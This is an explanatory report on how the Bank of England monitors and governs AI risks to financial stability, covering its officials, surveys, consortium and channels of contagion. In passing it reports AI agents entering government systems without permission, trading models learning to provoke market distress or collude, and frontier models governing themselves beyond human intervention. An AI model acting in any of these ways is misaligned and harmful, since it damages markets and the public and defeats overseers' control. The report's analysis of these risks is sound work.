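# The Bank of England's leadership on AI risks to financial stability

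## Who at the Bank of England is responsible for AI risk?

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, sets interest rates, issues banknotes, supervises banks and insurers, and watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. AI has become a growing part of that last job since 2019, when the Bank first surveyed financial firms about their use of it. The Bank is concerned that the use of AI by banks, investors or criminals could start a financial crisis or make one worse. For years it held that existing rules were enough, but in June 2026 it said they were not built for agentic AI, meaning systems that take a series of actions on their own to reach a goal they have been given.

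Several bodies with different jobs share responsibility for AI risk, and no single official is in charge of it. Some of the most important people involved have no legal power over the companies that build AI.

### The institutions and their powers

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank, supervises individual banks and insurers. It checks whether each firm has enough capital to absorb losses and systems that keep working under strain. This is microprudential regulation, which concerns the soundness of single firms. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), also part of the Bank, does macroprudential work, which concerns the stability of the whole financial system.

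If a bank buys an AI model to help it trade bonds, the Prudential Regulation Authority asks whether the bank understands the model and could survive its mistakes. The Financial Policy Committee asks what would happen if twenty banks had bought the same model and it led them all to sell on the same afternoon. Each bank might pass its own inspection, which is why the second question needs a separate committee.

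The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which is separate from the Bank, regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. If an AI model unfairly rejects loan applicants, that is mainly a matter for the FCA. The FCA's chief executive is a member of the FPC, alongside the Governor, four deputy governors, one of the Bank's executive directors, five external members and a non-voting Treasury official.

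The FPC monitors the financial system and publishes its findings, chiefly in a Financial Stability Report twice a year. It can warn in public and recommend action to anyone. If it makes a recommendation to the PRA or the FCA on a "comply or explain" basis, they must either act or say publicly why they have not. The strongest power Parliament gave it is to direct, or order, the two regulators to act, but only with tools that Parliament has approved, such as limits on mortgage lending and extra capital requirements for particular kinds of loan. None of these tools concerns technology, so on AI the FPC mostly monitors, warns and recommends. AI developers are outside its reach unless the Treasury names them critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. The regulators may then directly oversee the services those companies provide to finance.

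The FPC also has a secondary duty. Once it has looked after stability, it must support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. It therefore can't treat new uses of AI only as risks, and must also consider what would be lost by holding a useful technology back. This partly explains why Bank officials so rarely mention the dangers of AI without mentioning productivity too.

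The Bank of England combines monetary policy with microprudential and macroprudential work. Donald Kohn, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, told a conference in China that it is very rare for one institution to do all three and not easy to coordinate them well, as 亓 reported in *转型中的央行* (2026) for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

The Bank shares the work on AI with others. In June 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked the Bank who was in the lead on cyber threats to finance from frontier AI, the most capable general models available at a given time. Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, replied on 9 July that cyber resilience was "inherently a shared responsibility", and described the roles of five bodies instead of naming one in charge. The Bank and PRA work on it with the FCA and the Treasury, which is the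 lead government department for the sector's resilience. The National Cyber Security Centre supplies threat intelligence, and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, supplies expertise.

### The office-holders

Andrew Bailey has been Governor since March 2020 and chairs the FPC. He ran the PRA from 2013 to 2016 and the FCA from 2016 to 2020, so he has led both regulators that would have to act on an FPC recommendation. Since July 2025 he has also chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. The FSB cannot bind its members, but as chair Bailey can raise concerns internationally, including in regular letters to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies.

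Sarah Breeden, deputy governor for financial stability since November 2023, has set out much of the Bank's thinking on how AI could harm the financial system. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, she told a European Central Bank forum in Sintra that officials must ensure "the next technology surprise does not become a test of financial stability". She also questioned whether the existing rules would be adequate.

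Katharine Braddick, a former Treasury official, succeeded Sam Woods as head of the PRA during 2026. Woods had led it since 2016, and under him it applied its general rules on models and operational resilience to AI. The Bank of England's *Speeches* list includes a lecture on supervision by Woods on 12 May 2026 and a speech by Braddick on "The PRA's second decade" at Mansion House on 22 October. She therefore took over the supervision of individual firms just as the Bank was rethinking what to ask of them.

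Dave Ramsden, deputy governor for markets and banking, was the senior Bank figure in the AI Public-Private Forum, a group of officials and outside experts that met from 2020 to 2022. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, has done some of the most detailed thinking at the Bank about what happens when AI systems trade in markets. He spoke about this again on 11 November 2026 in a speech called "Principals and Agents".

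### Bailey's case for AI

Governor Bailey's view of AI starts with its potential to drive growth. In March 2025 he compared AI to the inventions behind the industrial revolution, according to Central Banking's *AI crucial for driving growth, says BoE governor*. He gave the fullest version of his view in *Can AI make Cutlery*, a speech on 21 May 2026 at the annual feast of the Cutlers' Company, the historic body of Sheffield's cutlery trades.

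Between 1990 and 2006, the amount the UK economy could produce grew by about 2.8% a year, of which productivity contributed 2.4 percentage points. In the fifteen years or so since the financial crisis, it has grown by 1.3% a year, with productivity contributing only 0.4 points. Bailey attributes the slowdown partly to the economy being between two general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy, keep improving, and make further inventions possible in many industries. He lists five so far: the steam engine, the internal combustion engine, chemistry, electricity, and computing with the internet. He thinks the next is most likely AI, especially when combined with robotics.

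What makes AI potent in his account is reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries an action, receives feedback and adjusts. A system that learns this way could take a business through much of the work between a first idea and a working product, with less time, money and human effort. (Bailey also put the title question to four chatbots. They agreed that AI can help make cutlery, usually as part of a larger manufacturing system.)

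Bailey does not expect productivity gains from AI soon. Eight decades passed between James Watt's first steam engine and steam's main contribution to growth. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and a meaningful boost to productivity took another forty years. These delays happen because other inventions have to arrive first, firms spend time experimenting, and statisticians are bad at measuring new things. Bailey thinks AI will move faster, since a new model now lasts three or four months before another replaces it, but he called when it will show up in the productivity figures "an open question".

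He was more guarded about jobs. AI can replace people in some tasks and create new tasks for others. It can also make firms productive enough to hire more people, or raise profits at the expense of wages. It is unclear from history which effect will dominate. British real wages stagnated until the 1840s while productivity rose, whereas electrification raised pay and the demand for skilled workers much more quickly. His only firm recommendation was to invest in education and AI skills.

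### Why the same history worries him about markets

Bailey's account of steam and electricity suggests that the gains from AI may be real but late. If so, share prices that assume early gains are too high, even though the technology works. Bailey had reached this conclusion by 6 November 2025. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey* (2025) reports that he told a press conference that AI could greatly raise productivity and AI shares could still be in a bubble, because the uncertainty was much more about future returns than about the technology's potential.

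In 2026 Bailey added a second point, that several companies are racing to sell similar products and some will lose. Yet "everybody is currently priced to be a winner", as the heading of City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI* put it. On 1 October, *'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026) reported a new version of the same complaint. At the time, the Bank was also pointing to about $450 billion of AI-related debt that companies had issued that year. If a company that has borrowed fails, the losses fall on its lenders as well as its shareholders.

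His thinking on this has been steady and does not depend on any view of how dangerous AI models are. His view of the models themselves has changed considerably more.

### From "alarmists" to a closed loop

In an October 2025 speech, Bailey called for a "pragmatic" and "open-minded" approach to AI. He told "the alarmists" that everyone had a responsibility to solve such problems "rather than just broadcast them" (MLex, *BOE's Bailey calls for 'pragmatic' approach to AI*, 2025).

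Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is unusually good at finding flaws in software. On 14 April 2026 Bailey said Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026), and he urged regulators to work out quickly what it meant.

Bailey's July letter to Hillier is calmer and more useful. He wrote that frontier models had planned and carried out cyber attacks on their own in test environments, but that this did not prove they could reliably break into well-defended targets in the real world. The models were costly to run at scale, their makers restricted access to the most powerful versions, and organisations so far seemed to have used them mainly for defence. He did not expect these limits to last, partly because models that anyone can download and adapt would probably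 catch up. Frontier AI might therefore change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk.

Two weeks later, Bailey (2026) responded to a Daily Mail article that had called the Bank's cyber defences unsophisticated. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, he rejected that description as "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous" but agreed that the threat was serious. He also used the letter to ask for countries to coordinate the testing of frontier models before wider deployment, as Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment* reports.

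He took that request to the G20 in a letter dated 28 August 2026, which the FSB published three days later. The letter focused on AI, whereas his previous two had dealt with matters such as the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern and said that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, as Phoebe Seers reported for Reuters. He wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders", as quoted in Fitzgerald's (2026) *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. According to the FSB's (2026) press release, he wanted governments to support the safe release and deployment of models, and financial firms to make sure that they and their main technology suppliers could recover from an attack. He also warned that investors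 were borrowing more to buy shares and bonds, which could amplify a fall in prices that optimism about AI had helped to push up.

The largest step came on 30 September, in an article on the Bank's website called "Frontier AI and the question of governance". In it, Bailey returned to a question he had raised but set aside at the Cutlers' Feast in May, whether a machine that learns from its own experience is still set up to achieve human objectives or is "moving on itself". He wrote that the most advanced models were improving themselves and that, without effective means of intervention, the process "resembles a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself". Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, quotes the passage and notes that it appeared as AI laboratories were disclosing more cases of agents behaving unexpectedly. In one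 case, OpenAI admitted that its agents had entered Australian government systems without permission.

Bailey's image of a closed loop goes further than the evidence he had offered in July. In a footnote to the Hillier letter, he had said only that frontier models were already helping to speed up parts of AI research, particularly coding and evaluation, which is well short of a model that governs itself. But the September argument is conditional. It describes where self-improvement leads if nobody can intervene, which is a reason to find out early whether intervention is possible.

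Bailey's remedy was modest compared with the problem he described. He called rigorous testing, before and after a model's release, "a sensible starting point", and said that formal regulation might follow but was the wrong place to begin. The headline of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, is more dramatic. In the wording that Ingham quotes, Bailey asked for something broader than an off switch, namely proof that "intervention is both possible and effective". He was also writing about AI laboratories, which the Bank does not regulate. He can tell a bank what to test, but to get a laboratory to test its models he has to persuade it or the government that oversees it.

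Bailey brought these concerns together in a lecture on central bank independence at the University of Zurich on 9 November 2026, only part of which was about AI. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports the risks he described. Investors might overestimate the returns from AI, be right about the returns but wrong about when they will arrive, or price rival companies as though all of them would succeed. The public might also lose trust in AI, which would lower the value of AI companies until someone dealt with the cause. Bailey would not say that a bubble existed, saying that "bubble spotting is an imprecise science". He treated cyber attacks as a further danger.

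The Governor's newest point is about trust, and it links his optimism about AI to his demand for control. "AI will succeed as a tool of humans," he said. If people will only accept AI that humans can reliably stop or correct, then testing protects the investment as well as the public. Developers would then have a commercial reason to do what he asks, which matters because he cannot compel them. But a company in a race may gain more from releasing first than it loses from a fall in trust that hurts its rivals too. Perhaps for that reason, he also asked this time for better reporting, monitoring and investigation when AI systems go wrong.

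He also said that AI investment was helping the British economy hold up better than expected, particularly in business services, but did not quantify the effect. Investment Week's headline the next morning was that AI investment was already helping the UK economy (*BoE's Bailey*, 2026), whereas EconoTimes had led its report of the same lecture with the risk to financial stability.

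## How does the Bank learn how financial firms use AI?

The Bank learns most of what it knows about AI in finance by asking the firms that use it. It has run a survey with the FCA since 2019. The two regulators also convened the AI Public-Private Forum from 2020 to 2022, and in 2025 they launched a standing successor, the AI Consortium. The Bank has learned a fair amount from these sources about which firms have AI and what they let it do, but much less about what happens when AI goes wrong, especially in several firms at once.

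### The AI Survey

Every two or three years the Bank and the FCA ask firms they regulate what AI they use, who built it, how much it does without human involvement and which risks worry them. The firms include banks, insurers, investment firms, non-bank lenders and companies that run payment and clearing systems. Whittaker (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a note from the law firm Burges Salmon, described the latest round as voluntary and open until 31 July. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives only anonymised results, grouped by sector. Anonymity probably makes firms more willing to answer, but it stops outsiders from checking their answers.

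| Round | Firms that answered | Firms using AI | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 106 | About two-thirds | Machine learning |
| 2022 | 71 | 58% | Machine learning |
| 2024 | 118 | 75% | AI, with questions on generative AI added |
| 2026 | 196 (105 in full) | 86% | AI, including agents |

The fall in AI use that the table shows between 2019 and 2022 is much more likely to reflect a different and smaller group of respondents than firms giving up AI. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the regulators also cautioned against comparing the later rounds directly, because the respondents and the scope had changed.

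The 2024 survey shaped the Bank's thinking for two years. Tech Monitor reported that AI was particularly common among insurers, 95% of which used it. About 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. About half of firms had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, which the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) linked to the spread of models bought from vendors.

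The regulators published the 2026 results on 26 October. One change since 2024 is the kind of AI that firms use. Foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, made up 17% of use cases in 2024, according to FIN. In 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The two categories are not identical, but the increase is too large to be explained by the difference in definitions.

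Firms also reported far more AI systems than before. They rated about 7% of their systems as highly material, meaning important to the business, down from 16% in 2024, but the number of highly material systems rose (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled, partly because more firms responded. Much of the growth was in operations and IT, which rose from about 22% of systems to 31%.

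#### What firms let agents do

Only the 105 firms that completed the full survey answered the detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The share with agents that support human decisions was also 80%. Agents that carry out actions within predefined rules were in use at 46% of firms, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

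The 2% reported in 2024 was a share of use cases, while the 2% in 2026 is a share of firms, so the matching figures do not show that nothing has changed. Two per cent of 105 firms is also only about two firms, too few to support any conclusion about a trend.

Firms most often used agents for coding and office productivity. About 16% used them for automated communication with customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive jobs such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Citing the Financial Times, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still did not let AI decide trades by itself.

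This is reassuring about the present. In November 2026 the FPC likewise judged that firms' use of agentic AI in systemically important functions remained limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Still, 9% of the full respondents is about nine firms, which could matter a great deal to a market if they were large dealers. The published percentages do not show whether they are.

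#### Suppliers and perceived risks

Outside suppliers provided 17% of reported AI in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Their share of highly material systems rose faster, from 35% to 53% in two years. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported in that category. In 2024 concentration was greater in cloud services than in models or data. The top three cloud providers had 73% of cloud relationships, while the top three model providers had 44% of model relationships and the top three data providers had 33% of data relationships.

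Firms now buy more than half of the AI systems they consider most important, but they know much less about these than about the systems they build. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of AI they had built themselves. Only 24% claimed it of AI from outside, and most said they knew such AI only superficially or in part. To manage AI from outside, 81% relied on contracts and vendors' assurances. When the regulators asked about difficulties in governing AI, 54% of firms chose applying the principles of model risk management, which require a bank to test a model and understand its limits, to a vendor's model. The regulators also found that 49% had difficulty overseeing systems that third parties provide or heavily influence.

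Firms expect their dependence on third parties to become more dangerous. Today 40% call critical dependence a high or severe concern, and 63% expect it to be one in the next one to three years. Firms worry more about cyber risk. The risk that attackers would exploit AI-related threats at scale was rated high or severe by 57% for today and by 80% for the next one to three years. These figures show that firms agree with the Bank about the main danger, but they measure opinion, and Mythos may have influenced it by putting cyber risk in the news a few months before the survey closed.

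#### What the survey cannot show

All of this is self-reported, and firms have a reason to look well run when they answer their own regulator. Among full respondents, 94% reported having firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously, reviewing them periodically or testing them for leaks. Firms were at least willing to admit that their practice was behind their policies.

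The averages also don't show how widely firms differ in the number of systems they use. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems, while almost half of respondents had ten systems or fewer. Percentages of systems therefore depend heavily on a few firms, while percentages of firms give a small lender the same weight as a global bank. Neither measures how much money depends on the systems, which the FPC would want to know in a crisis.

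The survey also does not reach every firm that matters. In April 2025 the FPC said it wanted more responses from "currently underrepresented sectors", without naming them. The Bank and the FCA attracted many more firms in 2026, but the 105 that gave full answers were fewer than the 118 that took part in 2024. A foreign hedge fund that neither body regulates could be an important trader of British government bonds and never receive the survey.

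The Bank also has to wait between surveys for new data. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* had to use the 2024 adoption figure while the regulators were still collecting answers for the next survey. At the pace of change Bailey described in May, models go through six to eight generations between surveys.

### The AI Public-Private Forum

The Bank and the FCA set up the AI Public-Private Forum in October 2020, partly to learn why firms struggle to control AI systems, which is hard to find out from a questionnaire. According to Finextra's *UK regulators set up AI insights forum*, the forum's aims at launch were to share information about practical difficulties, gather views on where principles, guidance or regulation could help, and consider whether such discussions should continue afterwards.

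About twenty experts from financial firms, technology companies and universities took part in the forum, with observers from other public bodies. Ramsden chaired it jointly with the FCA. The full group met quarterly for a year and held workshops between meetings. According to A-Team Insight's *Bank of England and FCA Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum Publishes Final Report*, the forum divided its work into data, model risk and governance.

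The final report, published in February 2022, started with data because many of AI's benefits and harms can be traced to it. A lending model trained on incomplete records will make poor decisions however good the algorithm is, so firms needed to know where their data came from and whether it was still suitable. The members thought most model risks were familiar from older statistical models, but AI made them harder to manage because its models were more complex, worked faster and had more uses. They advised firms to build AI governance on existing structures, with common standards for the whole firm and clear responsibility for what each system does.

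The report's conclusions supported the Bank's view at the time that existing rules could accommodate AI. They were only advice, and Shameek Kundu, a member, said before publication that the recommendations were not expected to become a binding framework, according to WatersTechnology's *UK regulatory consultation hopes to bridge gaps in AI adoption*. The regulators followed the report in October with a discussion paper, the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022).

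The forum's advice is still reasonably good for a single firm with a single model. But the members finished nine months before ChatGPT was released, and they were mostly thinking about models built for particular tasks, such as scoring a loan application. The advice also covers data, model risk and governance, which a firm can manage internally, and leaves out the FPC's question of what many firms' systems might do together.

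### The AI Consortium

The Bank and the FCA launched the AI Consortium on 2 May 2025, and this time the purpose included effects on the wider system from the start, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium* page. Breeden has co-chaired it with an FCA official, first Sarah Pritchard and, since February 2026, David Geale. By June 2026 it had 26 members, including people from HSBC, JPMorgan, Lloyds, Goldman Sachs, Mastercard and the London Stock Exchange Group, as well as universities, insurers and small technology firms. Many manage AI or its risks as part of their jobs, such as Commerzbank's head of model risk management and the head of responsible AI at Lloyds, who are both named in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium List of participants*.

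Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, two of the largest suppliers, also have members, so they take part in discussions about dependence on large suppliers. They know things about cloud computing that banks do not, but they also have a commercial interest in the outcome of these discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build many of the most capable models, do not appear in the published attendance lists.

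Members speak in a personal capacity, and the minutes do not attribute remarks to them. This lets people from rival firms speak more freely, but it makes the evidence hard to weigh, because readers cannot tell whether "some members" had direct experience of a failure or were speculating. Each set of minutes also states that members' views are not those of the Bank, the FCA or their employers, and should not be taken as a sign of future policy.

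The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record that at the first meeting, in May, members raised concerns ranging from biased credit scores to generative AI putting misleading information into markets. By October they had divided into four workshops, on concentration among suppliers, explainability, unusual high-impact uses of AI ("edge cases"), and contagion (the spread of trouble from one firm or market to others). According to the October minutes, Jonathan Hall of the FPC attended that meeting, where members gave the example of several firms using the same AI model to help write software. Their programs could become very similar, so that one flaw would appear in all of them. A year later the survey found that coding agents were among the most widely used AI agents.

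#### Could a kill switch stop payments?

The contagion workshop on 9 February 2026 discussed agentic systems, which may act so quickly that a firm has no time to refer a decision to a manager. The obvious protection is a kill switch, which turns the system off. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that some members asked whether using a switch could itself disrupt something essential, for example by impeding payments across the financial system.

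Suppose a large bank uses an AI system to check and release payments, and turns it off when it starts making mistakes. This stops the payments as well as the mistakes, and other banks that were counting on the money may be unable to make their own payments. So even an off switch that works perfectly can cause the kind of disruption it is meant to prevent. To turn the system off safely, the bank would need another way to process payments and enough staff to run it at short notice. It may have neither if it introduced AI to save money on both.

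This matters for Bailey's later demand that people be able to intervene in AI systems. Members did not conclude that kill switches were a bad idea, and in June they discussed them again as a control for consumer agents that might influence many customers' behaviour at once. They also considered narrower controls, such as keeping an agent's actions within fixed limits or separating the model's reasoning from the ordinary software that carries out its instructions. For example, if an agent may only send payments below a certain size, the software blocks any larger payment and lets the others through.

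Members were less confident about keeping a "human in the loop", where a person checks what the AI proposes. They thought this would get harder as agents moved from back offices into markets, and in June they said it might not be practical everywhere. This makes the survey less reassuring, because so many of the agents firms reported rely on a person to make the decision.

Some members doubted that AI posed a new danger to markets, since algorithms have traded for decades. Others replied that AI models, unlike older algorithms, may give different outputs for the same input, and that AI could operate on a larger scale. The minutes do not record a resolution.

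#### What the workshops had produced by June

By June the workshops had nearly finished. The edge-cases group proposed that a firm facing a failure should identify the type of failure, look for signs of it, collect the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls prepared in advance. The explainability group recommended managing the risks of a whole AI system, including its prompts and data sources, because a supplier can update one part without changing the others. The concentration group had surveyed its members' professional contacts and found few alternatives to the main providers of models and computing. This is weak evidence because the sample was made up of contacts, but it agrees with the AI Survey.

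The contagion group drew the most useful distinction, between sudden and gradual harm, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June. If a major provider fails, trouble may spread within minutes and everyone will notice. But losses may build slowly when many firms' models share a subtle error, and no single firm will have reason to think that others are making the same mistake, so someone would have to compare the firms to find out. The chairs said the workshops' results would go into a final publication later in the year and inform the Consortium's second phase.

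### The gaps the FPC named

In April 2025, the FPC said AI is hard to monitor because firms use it inside many internal processes. Its effects may therefore not show up quickly in the market prices and measures of financial strength that the committee usually watches. The FPC planned to combine the survey and the Consortium with information from supervisors, conversations with market participants, and regulatory and commercial data.

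Those conversations cover some of what the survey misses. High-frequency traders and hedge funds told Bank staff that they were experimenting with neural networks that could trade with minimal human involvement. The systems they were using were still largely rules-based, with a person involved. In many markets, firms did not have enough good data to train an autonomous trader, particularly for conditions unlike those of the past. These accounts are more informative than a survey percentage, but they depend on whom the Bank talks to and what those people choose to disclose.

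The committee also listed information it might need if the risks grew, including reports of AI-related incidents, more structured market intelligence, supervisory reviews of particular uses such as lending, and system-wide exercises. It wanted to understand "near misses" as well as failures.

The Bank has since added to its sources. The FPC asked the Bank and the FCA to do further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets, according to the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its reply to criticism from the Treasury Committee. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* describes a group it launched in July 2026, in which systemically important banks and market infrastructure companies share their experience of using frontier AI for cyber defence. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos,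 which puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets. A simulation can show how agents interact before firms use them with real money, but only for the agents and markets that the researchers build.

Incident reporting has been slower to develop. In June 2026, fourteen months after the FPC named it as a possible source of information, Consortium members were still suggesting more standardised reports so that firms could learn from one another's failures. For example, three insurers might each discover that a model has underestimated flood risk and correct their own prices, without learning that they all bought the model from the same vendor. If they had to report the fault in a common format, a regulator could see that they shared a vendor and warn its other customers.

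Such reports would be more timely than a survey every two years, but firms would have to decide what counts as an AI incident and be willing to report it to their supervisor. Firms also cannot report errors they have not noticed. To find the slow, shared errors that worried participants in the contagion workshop, the Bank would probably have to give many firms' systems the same test cases and compare the results. The system-wide exercises on the FPC's list could do this.

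## How could AI destabilise the financial system?

The FPC gave its fullest answer in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, which the Bank of England published on 9 April 2025. The committee considers a financial system stable if it can absorb a shock without making it worse and keep providing loans, payments and insurance. AI could weaken that ability if many lenders and insurers relied on models with the same flaw, if AI trading systems sold all at once or manipulated prices, if a supplier that many firms depend on failed, or if criminals used AI to attack the system. These were mostly future risks, because firms at the time used AI mainly for internal processes, customer support and fraud detection.

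### Shared flaws in lending and insurance

Banks use statistical models to help decide whom to lend to and at what rate. In 2025 they had only begun to use AI for this, though insurers already used it widely to set prices. Suppose many banks build their models from the same free software components or the same library of data, and a flaw in what they share makes one kind of borrower look safer than it is. Each bank lends too much to those borrowers and charges them too little interest. When the borrowers default, the banks all lose money at the same time and cut back their lending, including to households and businesses that had nothing to do with the mistake.

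The FPC compared this to the financial crisis of 2008, when lenders and investors had collectively mispriced risky debt. That mispricing did not involve AI, but AI could make such an error harder to find. In *Engaging with the machine*, a speech in Hong Kong on 31 October, Breeden (2024) listed five features that set the newest models apart. These models change as they learn, people often cannot explain their outputs, they train on more data than anyone can check, they come from a few developers, and they can act without a person's approval. Her example was a model that rates subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit records) as low-risk. If nobody can explain the rating, a bank can't easily tell whether the model has made an error or found a pattern that people had missed.

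A shared flaw can also do harm without causing a crash. If every insurer's model wrongly rates the same group of people as high-risk, those people cannot find a competitor that would assess them differently. Courts might rule years later that the decisions were unlawful, and the whole industry would then have to compensate customers at the same time.

### Why prudent firms can make a fragile market

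Many investment funds borrow to buy more than they could with their own money. This is called leverage, and it can turn a small fall in prices into a large wave of selling.

Suppose a fund with £10m of its own money borrows £90m and buys £100m of bonds. Its assets are ten times its own money, the most it allows itself. Bond prices then fall by 2%. The bonds are now worth £98m, but the fund still owes £90m, so only £8m is its own. At ten times leverage it can hold only £80m of bonds, so it must sell £18m, almost a fifth of its holding, and use the proceeds to repay debt.

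One fund can do this without disturbing the market. But suppose a hundred such funds run the same AI model, hold the same bonds and sell a combined £1.8bn of them on the same afternoon. If this lowers the price by another 1%, each fund loses a further £0.8m and has to sell £7.2m more. That is less than the £18m it sold the first time, so the selling may die out. If buyers are scarce and the price falls by 3% instead, each fund loses £2.4m and has to sell £21.6m. The second wave is then larger than the first, and a third will probably follow.

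Each of the hundred funds acted prudently by keeping to its borrowing limit and reducing its risk after a loss. The FPC explains that firms may lack the information or the incentive to consider how their actions affect the whole system. A manager who delayed selling to protect the market would only have to sell later, at a worse price.

AI could make this worse if funds use common models, because more of them may hold the same bonds to begin with, and fewer traders may disagree with the model and want to buy when the price falls. This could happen even if the funds use different suppliers, since their models might converge on similar designs. When government bonds fall in price, their yields rise, and lenders charge households more for mortgages and businesses more for loans.

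### AI that learns to profit from a crisis

In Hong Kong, Breeden also described a more troubling possibility. A trading model told only to make money might learn that it makes more when markets are in distress, and could then act to make distress more likely. For example, it might learn that a rival fund always sells a bond when its price falls below a certain level. By selling first, it could push the price low enough to trigger the rival's sale, then buy the bond back cheaply. Several models might also learn to collude. The FPC warned that such behaviour could emerge without the human manager intending or knowing about it.

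Jonathan Hall had set out much of this argument earlier in 2024, in a speech called "Monsters in the deep?". According to *Monsters in the deep*, a commentary by the lawyers Green, Cant and colleagues, the speech focused on deep learning, in which developers train neural networks on data. Hall thought that a market full of autonomous AI traders might reflect new information in prices better than one run by people, but be less able to withstand shocks. Both effects can arise when traders all interpret news the same way. They quickly move the price to the right level if they are correct, but nobody is left to take the other side if they are wrong. Hall wanted firms to test AI traders alongside other AI agents in simulated markets, and to set tight limits on their losses, before letting them trade with real money.

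Hall returned to the subject in "Principals and Agents", his November 2026 speech to a workshop on quantitative finance. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, whose aims may differ from the principal's. Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Liquidity here means being able to sell quickly without moving the price much, which depends on firms that stand ready to buy. If AI agents took over that job and withdrew together when conditions became unfamiliar, the hundred funds in the illustration would be much more likely to face the 3% fall than the 1% fall.

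Some academic research supports the worry about collusion. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes work by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback" investors, who buy because a price is rising and sell because it is falling. Speculators can push a price up, wait for these investors to follow, and then sell to them at a profit. The investors' trades make both the rise and the later fall larger.

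#### Project Logos

Breeden suggested in 2024 that regulators could use stress tests to learn how trading models would react to one another. The Bank runs a roughly similar experiment, Project Logos, with Germany's Bundesbank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements. The project simulates markets with AI agents to study whether the agents herd, meaning that they buy and sell together. Breeden had warned that agents could amplify volatility if they all responded alike to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026).

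The project is also meant to help officials decide how to respond. In June 2026, while the research was still under way, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* reported that one option was a circuit breaker, which limits or halts trading across a market when prices move too far. A useful experiment would give the same shock to agents that all use one model and to agents that use several. If only the first group herded, regulators could reduce the danger by encouraging firms to use different models. If both groups herded, a wider choice of suppliers would not help much, and officials would have to rely more on borrowing limits or circuit breakers.

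### The case that AI makes markets safer

AI could also prevent some of these crises. With a better model of its risks, a fund might have seen that a 2% fall was likely, borrowed less and avoided having to sell £18m of bonds. AI could also help prices reflect news faster, which would make them less likely to drift far from what an asset is worth. Investment managers might also use AI to tailor portfolios to each client, so that investors hold a wider variety of assets. The FPC's paper includes all of these arguments.

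Its conversations with high-speed trading firms and hedge funds were also reassuring. These firms tended to build their own models, and no single technique had generally outperformed the others, so they had little reason to copy one design. This is good evidence that firms won't all buy the same trading model from the same vendor, but weaker evidence against herding in general, because firms that train separate models on the same price history to predict the next price may still make similar trades. When the International Monetary Fund asked market participants and others about the risks of generative AI in capital markets, the most common answer was herding and market concentration.

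A shortage of data on unusual conditions has held firms back from autonomous trading. If they go ahead despite it, they might discover a model's weakness only during a crisis, when conditions are least like the past.

Many human traders think autonomous AI traders are still a long way off, because agents might go rogue and because relationships between people matter in trading (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). Traders have an interest in believing this, but their view fits what firms told the Bank in the 2026 AI Survey.

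AI may well make small losses rarer and large ones worse. Better risk management helps most with shocks like those in the models' training data. A long calm period could also encourage funds to borrow more, which would leave them more exposed to a shock that none of their models predicted.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

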